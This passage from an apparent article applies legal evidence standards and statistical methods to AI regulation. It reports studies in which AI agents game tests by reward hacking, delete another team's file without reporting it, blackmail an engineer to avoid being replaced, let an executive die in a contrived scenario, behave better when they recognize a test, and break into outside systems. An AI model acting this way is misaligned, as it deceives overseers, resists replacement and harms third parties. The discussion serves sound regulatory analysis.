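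The judges held that the government could establish a defect by showing "a significant number of failures", without showing what had caused them. Failures caused by foreseeable misuse counted, but those caused by age and wear did not. GM could still win by proving that owners had abused their trucks in ways it could not have foreseen. Because some owners had plainly loaded far too much weight onto their trucks, the judges sent the case back for a possible trial on that point.

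A federal trial court explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987) that a "significant number" of failures only has to be more than trivial, not a substantial percentage of the total. Even the projected 1,503 failures were less than 0.2 percent of the 810,000 wheels. One reason to accept such a low threshold is that the order was mild, since GM only had to notify owners of the defect.

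The government lost a later case about allegedly defective brakes in GM's 1980 X-cars. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the broken wheels in the earlier case, which were "tell-tale" signs of a defect. A skid is more ambiguous than a snapped wheel because it might be caused by a wet road rather than bad brakes.

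AI harms vary in the same way. If an AI agent deletes a company's files after its user told it not to, the failure is about as plain as a broken wheel. A patient who stops taking tablets after using a chatbot is more like a skidding car. The distinction between kinds of misuse could also apply to AI. Developers know that users will try to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards, so they could not blame the user every time this works. They would have a better excuse if someone had spent weeks on an attack that nobody had foreseen.

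### The EU's precautionary principle

European Union law has a general principle for acting under scientific uncertainty. The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), was about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines less effective. Nobody had proved this was happening, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, banned it in feed anyway, along with three other antibiotics.

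The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the precautionary principle lets authorities act before scientists have fully demonstrated a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Authorities must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and the data available at the time must adequately support their concern. They may depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court also rejected "zero risk" as a goal, because no activity is entirely free of risk.

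This version of the precautionary principle avoids much of Phillips and Goodman's criticism, described earlier, that precaution means restricting a product until somebody proves it harmless. Authorities may restrict a product but do not have to, and they need evidence to do so. The restriction must also be proportionate, and the court treated weighing its costs against its benefits as part of proportionality.

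OSHA's benzene limit might have passed this test, since scientists knew benzene caused cancer at higher doses and some believed no dose was safe. A fear about an AI model would probably fail if it rested only on a thought experiment.

### What a reviewing court checks

How sure an agency must be before it acts is a separate question from how closely judges will check its work. In the United States, most agency rules stand unless judges find them "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit studied a record of more than 10,000 pages but asked only whether the EPA's conclusion had a rational basis. The majority said it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead on the same evidence.

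For some rules, including OSHA's, Congress requires "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. A judge can therefore uphold a finding that they personally think is more likely wrong than right. Under Stevens's opinion in the benzene case, OSHA itself had to conclude that a significant risk was more likely than not, and substantial evidence had to support that conclusion.

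An agency must also explain how it got from the evidence to its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a federal agency's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had concluded that the automatic belts might not work as hoped, but had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead. A regulator may therefore need to justify withdrawing a protection as well as imposing one.

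Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dates from 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they can consider the agency's view. They still defer to agencies on facts and policy judgments, and Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term.

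Suppose an AI law let a regulator restrict models that "endanger" users, and the regulator estimated a 30 percent chance that a chatbot was harmful. Judges would probably defer to that estimate if it were well supported, but they would decide for themselves whether a 30 percent chance of that harm was enough to "endanger" users. In *Ethyl*, by contrast, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of that word, though they also found it the most natural one. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the evidence threshold into the law.

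### A false alarm and a delay

The iron ore plant shows what a low threshold can cost. The company proposed to spend about $243 million on moving its waste to land and cleaning up its air emissions. *Asbestos releases in Silver Bay, Minnesota* (Huch, 2024) reports that later studies failed to establish a serious threat from swallowing the fibers. The fear about drinking water therefore looks like a false alarm, but the money was not all wasted, because it also paid for reducing the dust and the discharges violated other pollution rules. The Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company* reports that residents had complained for years that the waste was killing fish and clouding the lake. The trial judge's order to stop at once would have made the mistake much more expensive.

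The benzene limit shows the harm a high evidence threshold can do. After losing in court in 1980, OSHA took until 1987 to reissue the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. *Quantitative Assessment of Lives Lost Due to Delay in the Regulation of Occupational Exposure to Benzene* (Nicholson and Landrigan, 1989) estimated that exposures above that limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra leukemia deaths. The low end of that range is roughly ten times the number implied by the industry witness's calculation for the same period.

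Whether the delay was a mistake depends on how many deaths the limit would have prevented. On OSHA's original figures, complying during those years would have cost about $750 million, or between $1.5 million and $25 million per death prevented. The limit looks clearly worthwhile at the high estimate of deaths and debatable at the low one. The $750 million figure somewhat overstates the savings from waiting, because companies still had to make much of the investment later. The Supreme Court had good reason to want an estimate of the risk, but on Nicholson and Landrigan's figures, each year without the limit led to roughly 3 to 50 deaths.

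Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that demands for more evidence will delay AI regulation, just as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to put off action. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". These cases can't show how often early warnings are wrong, because the harm in them turned out to be real. A company's criticism of the evidence may also be correct even if the company benefits from delay.

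Their argument is stronger for rules that would make AI companies more transparent, since those rules produce evidence. On this point they may be close to the article they criticize, in which researchers led by Rishi Bommasani asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

### The tests compared

In the running example, the university team's early figures were six hospital admissions against two. They implied a 24 percent chance that the chatbot triples the risk of admission, which would put an extra 1 in 500 users in hospital. The last column of the table applies each test to those figures alone.

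| Decision | What the authority must show | What happened | Are the early figures enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reserve Mining* (1975) | A reasonable medical concern | The company got time to move its waste | Probably, for a gradual fix |
| *Ethyl* (1976) | A significant risk, given how severe the harm would be | The EPA's phased cuts in lead survived | Probably, for a gradual fix |
| Benzene (1980) | That a significant risk is more likely than not | OSHA's limit fell | No, but the 65 percent chance from all the evidence together could be |
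| *General Motors* (1975) | A significant number of failures not due to age or wear, unless the maker proves unforeseeable abuse | The case went back to the trial court | No, because they don't identify any clear failures |
| *Pfizer* (2002) | More than a hypothetical risk, after a thorough assessment | The ban survived | Possibly, if the assessment covers the other evidence too |

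## Evidence from tests of a model's behavior

A behavioral test like the one that produced eight bad answers in 200 conversations can take only an afternoon, while the university team's study will take two years. Such a test will therefore often be the first solid evidence an AI regulator gets. The closest comparison is toxicology, where researchers control the dose and can repeat an experiment but usually give animals far more of a chemical than people encounter. AI testers can test the product itself instead of using a stand-in like a lab animal, but their scenarios can be as far from ordinary use as those doses are.

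### From a scenario to a rate

Testers write scenarios, run the model in each one, decide which runs count as failures, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. They often run a scenario several times because a model can respond differently to the same message.

Some scenarios make a failure easy to recognize. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent whose code passed the faulty test had probably cheated by exploiting the flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking.

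Medical advice is harder to grade. If the chatbot tells a patient that some people manage without the drug, two doctors may disagree about whether that is advice to stop taking it, so the regulator should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any answers.

Testers often use another AI model as the grader, and its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the grader misses 20 percent of bad answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones:

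| True rate of bad advice | Bad answers flagged, per 10,000 conversations | Good answers flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 320 | 96 | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 1.1% |

In the second row, the measured rate is 11 times the true one. Checking every flagged answer by hand would remove the false alarms, but would not find the bad answers that the grader missed. Vaid therefore had language models check all the flagged code and a random tenth of the rest, without telling them which experimental condition it came from. In the first experiment, 22 percent of the automatic flags were wrong, and after a revision, fewer than 1 percent were. The language models doing the checking could have made some of the same mistakes as the grader.

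AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also used an AI grader to look for cheating in its tests. It treats its results as lower bounds because the grader may have missed some cases. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, similarly warns that its counts of cheating reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. Relying on the models' own judgments of their behavior would be worse. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts, but afterward they said this was wrong less than half the time.

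The choice of denominator can also change the rate a lot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5 percent of runs, including 26.1 percent in which they passed without cheating. Cheated passes were therefore 37 percent of all passes but about 15 percent of all runs. Kouremetis contrasts the 37 percent with a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs. The 15 percent is a fairer comparison, and it is still about 50 times the NIST rate. Different models and different graders could each explain part of that gap.

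Finally, testers should report a range along with the failure rate. Eight failures in 200 conversations is 4 percent, but a chatbot with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent could plausibly have produced that result. Even this range is valid only if the 200 conversations were independent.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the developer changes the chatbot and then runs 1,000 conversations without a single failure. It would be natural to report a rate of zero. But if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95 percent convention, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

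(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Independent runs without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true rate could still be zero. How much a clean result should reassure the regulator depends on the failure rate it feared. If it feared a rate of 1 percent, 1,000 clean runs nearly rule that out, because a chatbot that failed that often would get through all 1,000 only about once in 23,000 tests. But a chatbot with a rate of 0.1 percent would get through 37 percent of the time. If the regulator began with a 10 percent chance of that rate and a 90 percent chance that the chatbot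 never fails, the clean result should lower the 10 percent to about 4 percent, which is still above the 1 percent threshold for requesting information in the earlier example.

A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied one of its models, OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. More runs can lower the upper bound on the failure rate in one setting, but not in settings that nobody tested.

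### Runs that share a scenario

The rule of three can be badly wrong when many runs come from the same scenario. The 1,000 clean conversations might come from ten scripts run 100 times each. Perhaps the chatbot gives the bad advice only when patients mention that their doctor is on vacation. If none of the ten scripts includes that detail, running each one another 100 times will not reveal the problem.

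In the extreme case, every run of a script gives the same result, so the testers have effectively seen ten cases rather than 1,000. The chatbot could then fail in as many as 26 percent of scripts like these, instead of 0.3 percent.

Real tests usually fall somewhere in between. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs that a test is worth is

effective runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

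where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). If the original 200 conversations used ten simulated patients with 20 runs each, and ρ is 0.5, they are worth only 19 independent runs. The plausible range for the chatbot's rate then widens from 2–8 percent to about 1–23 percent.

One of Vaid's experiments shows how large the problem can be. He placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On one programming task, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On another, none of 3,055 observations (one per agent per round) showed cheating. Someone who had seen only the second task and treated the agents as independent would have put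 the upper limit on the cheating rate at 0.1 percent.

Testers should therefore usually add scenarios before adding repeats. Most of Vaid's other experiments used 14 programming problems with six agents on each, and he compared agents working on the same problem. That prevents an especially tempting problem from distorting the comparison, but 14 is still a small sample.

The same limitation affects the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

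The cheating rates for 20 models ran from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That difference is far too large to be noise, but smaller differences could be. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could still cheat in about 11 percent of similar ones.

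### Compared with what?

In toxic tort cases, the comparison group is usually people who were not exposed to the substance, but for an AI model there are several reasonable choices. Here is Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1 percent against four of them, with an invented figure for people:

| Comparator | Comparator's rate | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, with the task left undone | 0% | Undefined |
| A human doing the same tasks (invented) | 6% | 0.7 |
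| The earlier Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 0.3 |
| A rival, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 5.1 |

The model therefore looks much safer than the alternative if the figure used is 0.3, and much more dangerous if it is 5.1. A developer would naturally quote the first figure and a competitor the second.

The regulator should choose a comparator that matches the action it is considering. For a rollback, it should compare the new version with the old one. For a required filter, it should compare the same chatbot with and without the filter. For a withdrawal, it should compare the chatbot with whatever users would turn to instead, which could be a rival chatbot, a website or nothing. A rival is a poor comparator for deciding whether a behavior is acceptable at all, because if every chatbot told 40 percent of patients to stop their tablets, each would have a relative risk of 1 against the others.

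The choice of comparison matters even within one set of experiments. Agents in Vaid's teams could see a shared record of their teammates' code and a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

| Agents who cheated | Comparison group | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 44% of those with a cheating neighbor | 2% of those without one | 22 |
| 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat | 4% of those who saw only honest work | 24 |
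| 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat | 7% of agents working alone | 13 |
| 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat | 33% of team agents in the first round, with an empty record | 2.8 |

The last comparison group cheated so often because it was told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 single agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that were not told.

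The network result is slightly weaker evidence of cause than the others, despite its relative risk of 22. Cheating became more common in later rounds, but by then agents had also had more time to see honest code fail, which independently encouraged cheating. Vaid avoided this problem in other experiments by planting the record and changing one feature at a time. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for one OpenAI model and from 9 to 86 percent for another, giving relative risks of 2.2 and 9.6. The first model has the smaller relative risk even though it ended up cheating more often because, as with hospital admissions, a high background rate makes the relative risk look small.

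Vaid's pooled estimate for seeing an accepted cheat is an odds ratio of 119, not a relative risk. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, while a relative risk divides their probabilities. For the rise from 44 to 96 percent, the odds ratio is about 31 and the relative risk is about 2.2. The two measures are close only when the behavior is rare.

These relative risks are for AI agents, not people, but they are useful to a regulator choosing a fix. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment where nothing was labeled "accepted", 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. An order to "add oversight" could therefore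 have very different effects depending on which kind the developer chose.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario. A model with access to a fictional company's email learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It could accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives a wider range of 65 to 96 percent for leading models that faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals.

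In a more extreme version, the models could cancel an emergency alert, and most of them took actions that led to an executive's death. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived". It also acknowledged that its scenarios forced a choice between failure and harm, whereas real workplaces usually offer other options.

This criticism affects what the 96 percent means more than whether it is correct. The figure is the rate of blackmail given a threat of replacement, a compromising secret and no good alternative. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require multiplying it by how often all three conditions occur together. For every model on the list, the result would be about one in a million if they occur together once in a million deployments, but about a thousand times higher if they do so once in a thousand. That uncertainty matters far more than the difference between 79 and 96 percent.

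The blog post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests. There is a good case for using them for hazard identification, which means finding out what harm is possible. Anthropic's researchers argued that because models from different companies behaved alike, the cause was probably not one company's training method. That is worth knowing even if the scenario almost never occurs, but it is a much stronger basis for further testing than for an estimate of harm.

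The models in that study are now old, so its percentages are not evidence of how often current models behave this way. Much of the testing in 2026 has measured more ordinary misconduct, often in scenarios that give the model an honest option. Of the 22 models Kouremetis tested, 21 cheated, as did all five that AISI tested. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's runs with an accepted cheat in view. In Gray Swan's tests, Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of these cheating tests shows whether the newer models would still resort to blackmail.

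Better scores may also exaggerate the improvement. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post from September 2026, points out that Astra came out less than two months after Sol, a model with serious reward hacking problems. If OpenAI trained the two in similar ways, it would have had to correct those problems very quickly. The post is partly speculative, and GPT-6.2 Astra later had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. But any sudden improvement raises the reasonable question of whether the developer fixed the behavior or only its appearance in tests.

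### From the test to ordinary use

Artificial details can make a test less informative. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a scoring guide for realism that takes points off for fake-looking phone numbers, a chief executive named John Smith, and suspiciously convenient tool results. According to the guide, bad behavior in an unrealistic scenario may be a concern, but it is harder to predict conduct in real use from it. A regulator could have people score each scenario for realism without seeing the test results, then check whether the failure rate changes with realism.

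Artificial details also help models recognize that they are in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which used simulated environments, found that most of the models, in a majority of runs, considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated. A test could overstate the danger if a model does things it would not otherwise do because it thinks nothing is real, or understate it if the model behaves better than usual because it realizes someone is checking its conduct.

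The second bias could be large. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 6 percent of the conversations it takes for real, but in only 1 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 60 percent of tests, testers would measure a rate of 3 percent, half the rate in ordinary use. They could compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

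*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* explains that if two accounts fit all the observations equally well, further observations of the same kind cannot show which is true. A thousand more clean test runs would therefore not show whether a chatbot is well behaved or just recognizes tests. The regulator would need different evidence, such as conversations copied from real logs.

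Another common gap is that testers may run a model without the filters and standing instructions that surround it in the product, which can make a big difference to its behavior. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and warned them of the consequences, the rate he calls cheat propensity fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. (That rate presumably includes failed attempts, since it is higher than the 15 percent of runs in which a model passed by cheating.) Four models cheated more after being told not to, though some of those increases may have been chance, since each model had only about 23 runs in each condition. A developer can fairly object to a test that left out its safeguards, but it should then have to show that they work.

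A test result becomes less useful when the developer releases a new version of the model. If a regulator had ordered a fix because Opus 5 scored 14.1 percent, the developer could reply that Opus 5.5 scores 4.1 percent. The easiest way to settle such a dispute is to run the same test on the new version, but this works only if the developer has not trained the model on the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers and customers and found that keeping tests secret made most scores match users' satisfaction more closely, but made a few match it less closely. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate, not a prediction.

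### What would make a result transferable

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* distinguishes three kinds of validity. It is mainly about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but the distinctions also apply to tests of AI models.

- **Construct validity** is whether the test measures what it claims to. An agent that deletes another team's file may be careless rather than dishonest.
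- **Internal validity** is whether the result holds up within the test itself. Vaid's experiments do well here, because he could show agents the same cheat and change only its label.
- **External validity** is whether the result extends to the people, circumstances and period in which the product will operate.

For external validity, the mix of scenarios has to resemble real use. Suppose the chatbot's logs show what kinds of conversations patients have about medication, and testers measure the rate of bad advice in each:

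| Conversation | Share of real use | Rate of bad advice | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question about a drug | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Complaint about side effects | 9% | 4% | 0.36% |
| Insistence on stopping | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All | 100% | | 0.65% |

The original test covered only complaints about side effects, so the 4 percent rate it found was about six times the overall rate. A developer that tested only factual questions would have reported less than a sixth of the overall rate. The table also shows that a fix would help with the most insistent patients, who have 1 percent of the conversations but receive 31 percent of the bad advice.

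The regulator can then check the prediction by having graders read 10,000 real conversations about medication, where they should find roughly 65 with bad advice. Finding 60 would be good evidence that the test's results hold in ordinary use, but finding 300 would show that the test failed to capture something important. The developer should repeat the check after major updates.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes that institutions record this reasoning in a "Validity Case", which links the evidence and its assumptions to the uses they support. For a behavioral test, this could be a short document that lists the model version, the safeguards in place, how testers chose the scenarios, and which regulatory decisions the result can support.

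### What a test alone can justify

A test with obvious flaws can still justify asking for more evidence, because the threshold for that is low. Eight bad answers to an unrealistic script would be enough for a regulator to request logs or require a better test.

Requiring a fix takes more evidence, but perhaps not much more. The same article suggests asking whether an action is justified across the whole range of values consistent with the evidence. For the chatbot, that range was about 1 to 23 percent in conversations where patients complain of side effects. If a cheap filter would be worthwhile even at 1 percent, the regulator can require it without first narrowing the range. A withdrawal that would make sense only above 15 percent should wait for more evidence.

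A test also gives stronger evidence of harm when the behavior causes the harm directly. When an agent deletes files it should have left alone, the damage is part of the behavior, so a realistic test comes close to showing the harm. A test of the chatbot's advice gives weaker evidence of harm, because patients may ignore the advice.

AISI warns that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheat at the same rate, and could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A regulator that sets a fixed limit on the rate of cheating, such as 5 percent, would therefore have to lower it as models improve.

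Tests matter most before a model's release, when nobody outside the developer has used it and there are no injuries to count. If a realistic test of the unreleased model with its safeguards on showed that it often broke into other companies' computers, the regulator would have good reason to delay the release without waiting for a real victim.

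## Evidence from incident reports

Once a model is in use, unplanned evidence starts to arrive. A doctor writes to the regulator, a newspaper covers a lawsuit, or a company discovers that its own AI agent has broken into somebody's servers. The regulator in the running example heard about the five hospital patients this way. A good report can show that something happened and, if logs back it up, can often show how. But it usually can't show how often the same thing happens, or whether it would happen less often with another product or without one.

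### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories, gives each event its own number. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries from May through July 2026. An earlier roundup by Atherton (2025) lists 101 for August through October 2025. The later count is 47 percent higher, but harm from AI did not necessarily rise by the same amount.

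Atherton, who edits the database, warns against using the numbers like that. Some of the new entries come from old news, including one about a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, then searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. The search was worth doing, but it makes Kosovo look like one of the worst places in the world for AI harm.

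Entries also differ enormously in size, though each counts once. In one, scammers reportedly sent a Florida couple a fake picture of their missing puppy. In another, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger, with about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to label each cluster of news stories as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (plausible harm) or neither, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The same page gives the number of new entries per day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. In many of the hazards, nothing went wrong. Recent examples include a call for regulation by the UN's human rights chief and a television interview in which the head of Anthropic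 warned about future AI agents.

The total is therefore a better measure of news coverage of concerns about AI than of harm. It is still useful for following public attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it this way, sorting the entries into 14 themes and tracking how each theme's share of coverage changes.

### Why more reports may not mean more harm

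The most basic problem with counting incident reports is that the count has no denominator, such as the number of times people used AI. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, used the AI Incident Database to show that reports rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. If people's use of AI doubled each year over that period, the number of reports per use fell by a quarter each year. The OECD notes that incidents have recently received more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news. That share could shrink without AI getting safer, for example if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

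Most harm probably never reaches a database, and sometimes even the victim doesn't know about it. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The company managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed.

Publicity can change the number of reports without any change in the harm. Suppose the chatbot puts 100 patients in hospital every month and doctors report 5 percent of them, so the regulator receives five reports. If a front-page story raises the reporting rate to 30 percent, the regulator receives 30. The 2026 break-ins show a similar effect. OpenAI disclosed one on July 21. That announcement prompted Anthropic to check for others, and on July 30 it disclosed three more, the earliest dating from January. The cluster of disclosures in July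 therefore partly reflects when companies started checking.

Duplicates also raise the count. The OECD's software adds articles to an existing entry for four days, and the OECD says later articles will probably appear as a separate event. For September 12, 2026, the monitor has one entry about AI executives calling for slower development and another about two of the same executives agreeing to it. These look like the same story. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and handles duplicates better. For example, it files OpenAI's break-in as a single incident with 12 reports.

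### Screening reports for a signal

Drug regulators have faced these problems for decades. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many people took each drug without trouble. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), doesn't require that number. Regulators use it to check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product, compared with reports about other products.

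Suppose a regulator has collected 2,200 reports about AI models:

| | Self-harm | Everything else | All reports | Share about self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 12 | 188 | 200 | 6% |
| All other models | 30 | 1,970 | 2,000 | 1.5% |

PRR = (12/200) / (30/2,000) = 6% / 1.5% = 4

A widely used screen flags a combination of product and harm if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what we would expect if every model had the same share of self-harm reports. In that case the first model would have 3.8 such reports instead of 12. To calculate chi-squared, the regulator squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers in each of the four cells, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. The total here is 19.7, while a value of 4 corresponds roughly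 to the usual 5 percent cut-off for statistical significance. The first model passes all three tests easily.

The flagged model can have a ratio of 4 and still have fewer self-harm reports per user than the other models, so the ratio does not mean that the model quadruples anyone's risk. If the flagged model has 10 million users and the other models together also have 10 million, there are 1.2 self-harm reports per million users of the flagged model and 3 per million users of the others.

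The ratio can also move a long way when nobody's risk has changed:

| Change in the reports | New calculation | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | (12/200) / (30/2,000) | 4 |
| Nine of the 12 families reported only because of a well-known lawsuit, and the regulator removes them | (3/191) / (30/2,000) | 1.0 |
| The 12 reports describe four cases, three times each, and the regulator merges them | (4/192) / (30/2,000) | 1.4 |
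| Users of the model also send in 400 complaints about billing | (12/600) / (30/2,000) | 1.3 |
| Users of other models send in 2,000 complaints about invented citations | (12/200) / (30/4,000) | 8 |

The fourth row is the most worrying, because a developer could hide a real signal by encouraging its customers to report trivial problems. The screen can also miss a model that is dangerous in every way, because if the model causes ten times as much of every kind of harm, the shares stay the same and every ratio is 1.

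This screen and the American courts both use a threshold of 2 by coincidence. The courts' threshold comes from arithmetic: when a relative risk passes 2, more than half of the cases among exposed people are beyond the number expected without the exposure. The screen's threshold is a convention that keeps the list of signals short enough for people to investigate, so an agency with more staff could use 1.5. Putting the PRR of 4 into the courts' formula would give a meaningless 75 percent probability of causation.

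A regulator should also expect false signals, because it will screen many combinations at once. With 20 models and 30 kinds of harm there are 600 combinations, and about 14 would show an excess large enough to pass the chi-squared test by chance alone. The other two tests would remove some of those. A signal that passes all three is a reason to read the 12 reports, remove duplicates and ask the developer for its logs. The earlier example put the threshold for an information request at a 1 percent probability of harm, which a signal like this would normally meet.

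### Crashes per mile

Incident reporting is better for driverless cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the U.S. car-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, also publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate.

Even so, the calculation took a lot of work. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a group funded by American car insurers, describe it in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers deleted hundreds of redundant records and set aside incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736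 to the police.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That was 68 percent below the rate for human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The researchers also counted 50 such crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate rates because neither company had published its mileage.

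The comparison is imperfect because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out, Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study and often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The empty cars matter less for the overall crash rate than for the finding that Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo's researchers found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. They found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

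More recent figures from Waymo, covering 271 million miles through June 2026, show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers never report. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 percent. A regulator can dispute that adjustment with Waymo, and is in a much better position than if there were no crash rate to examine.

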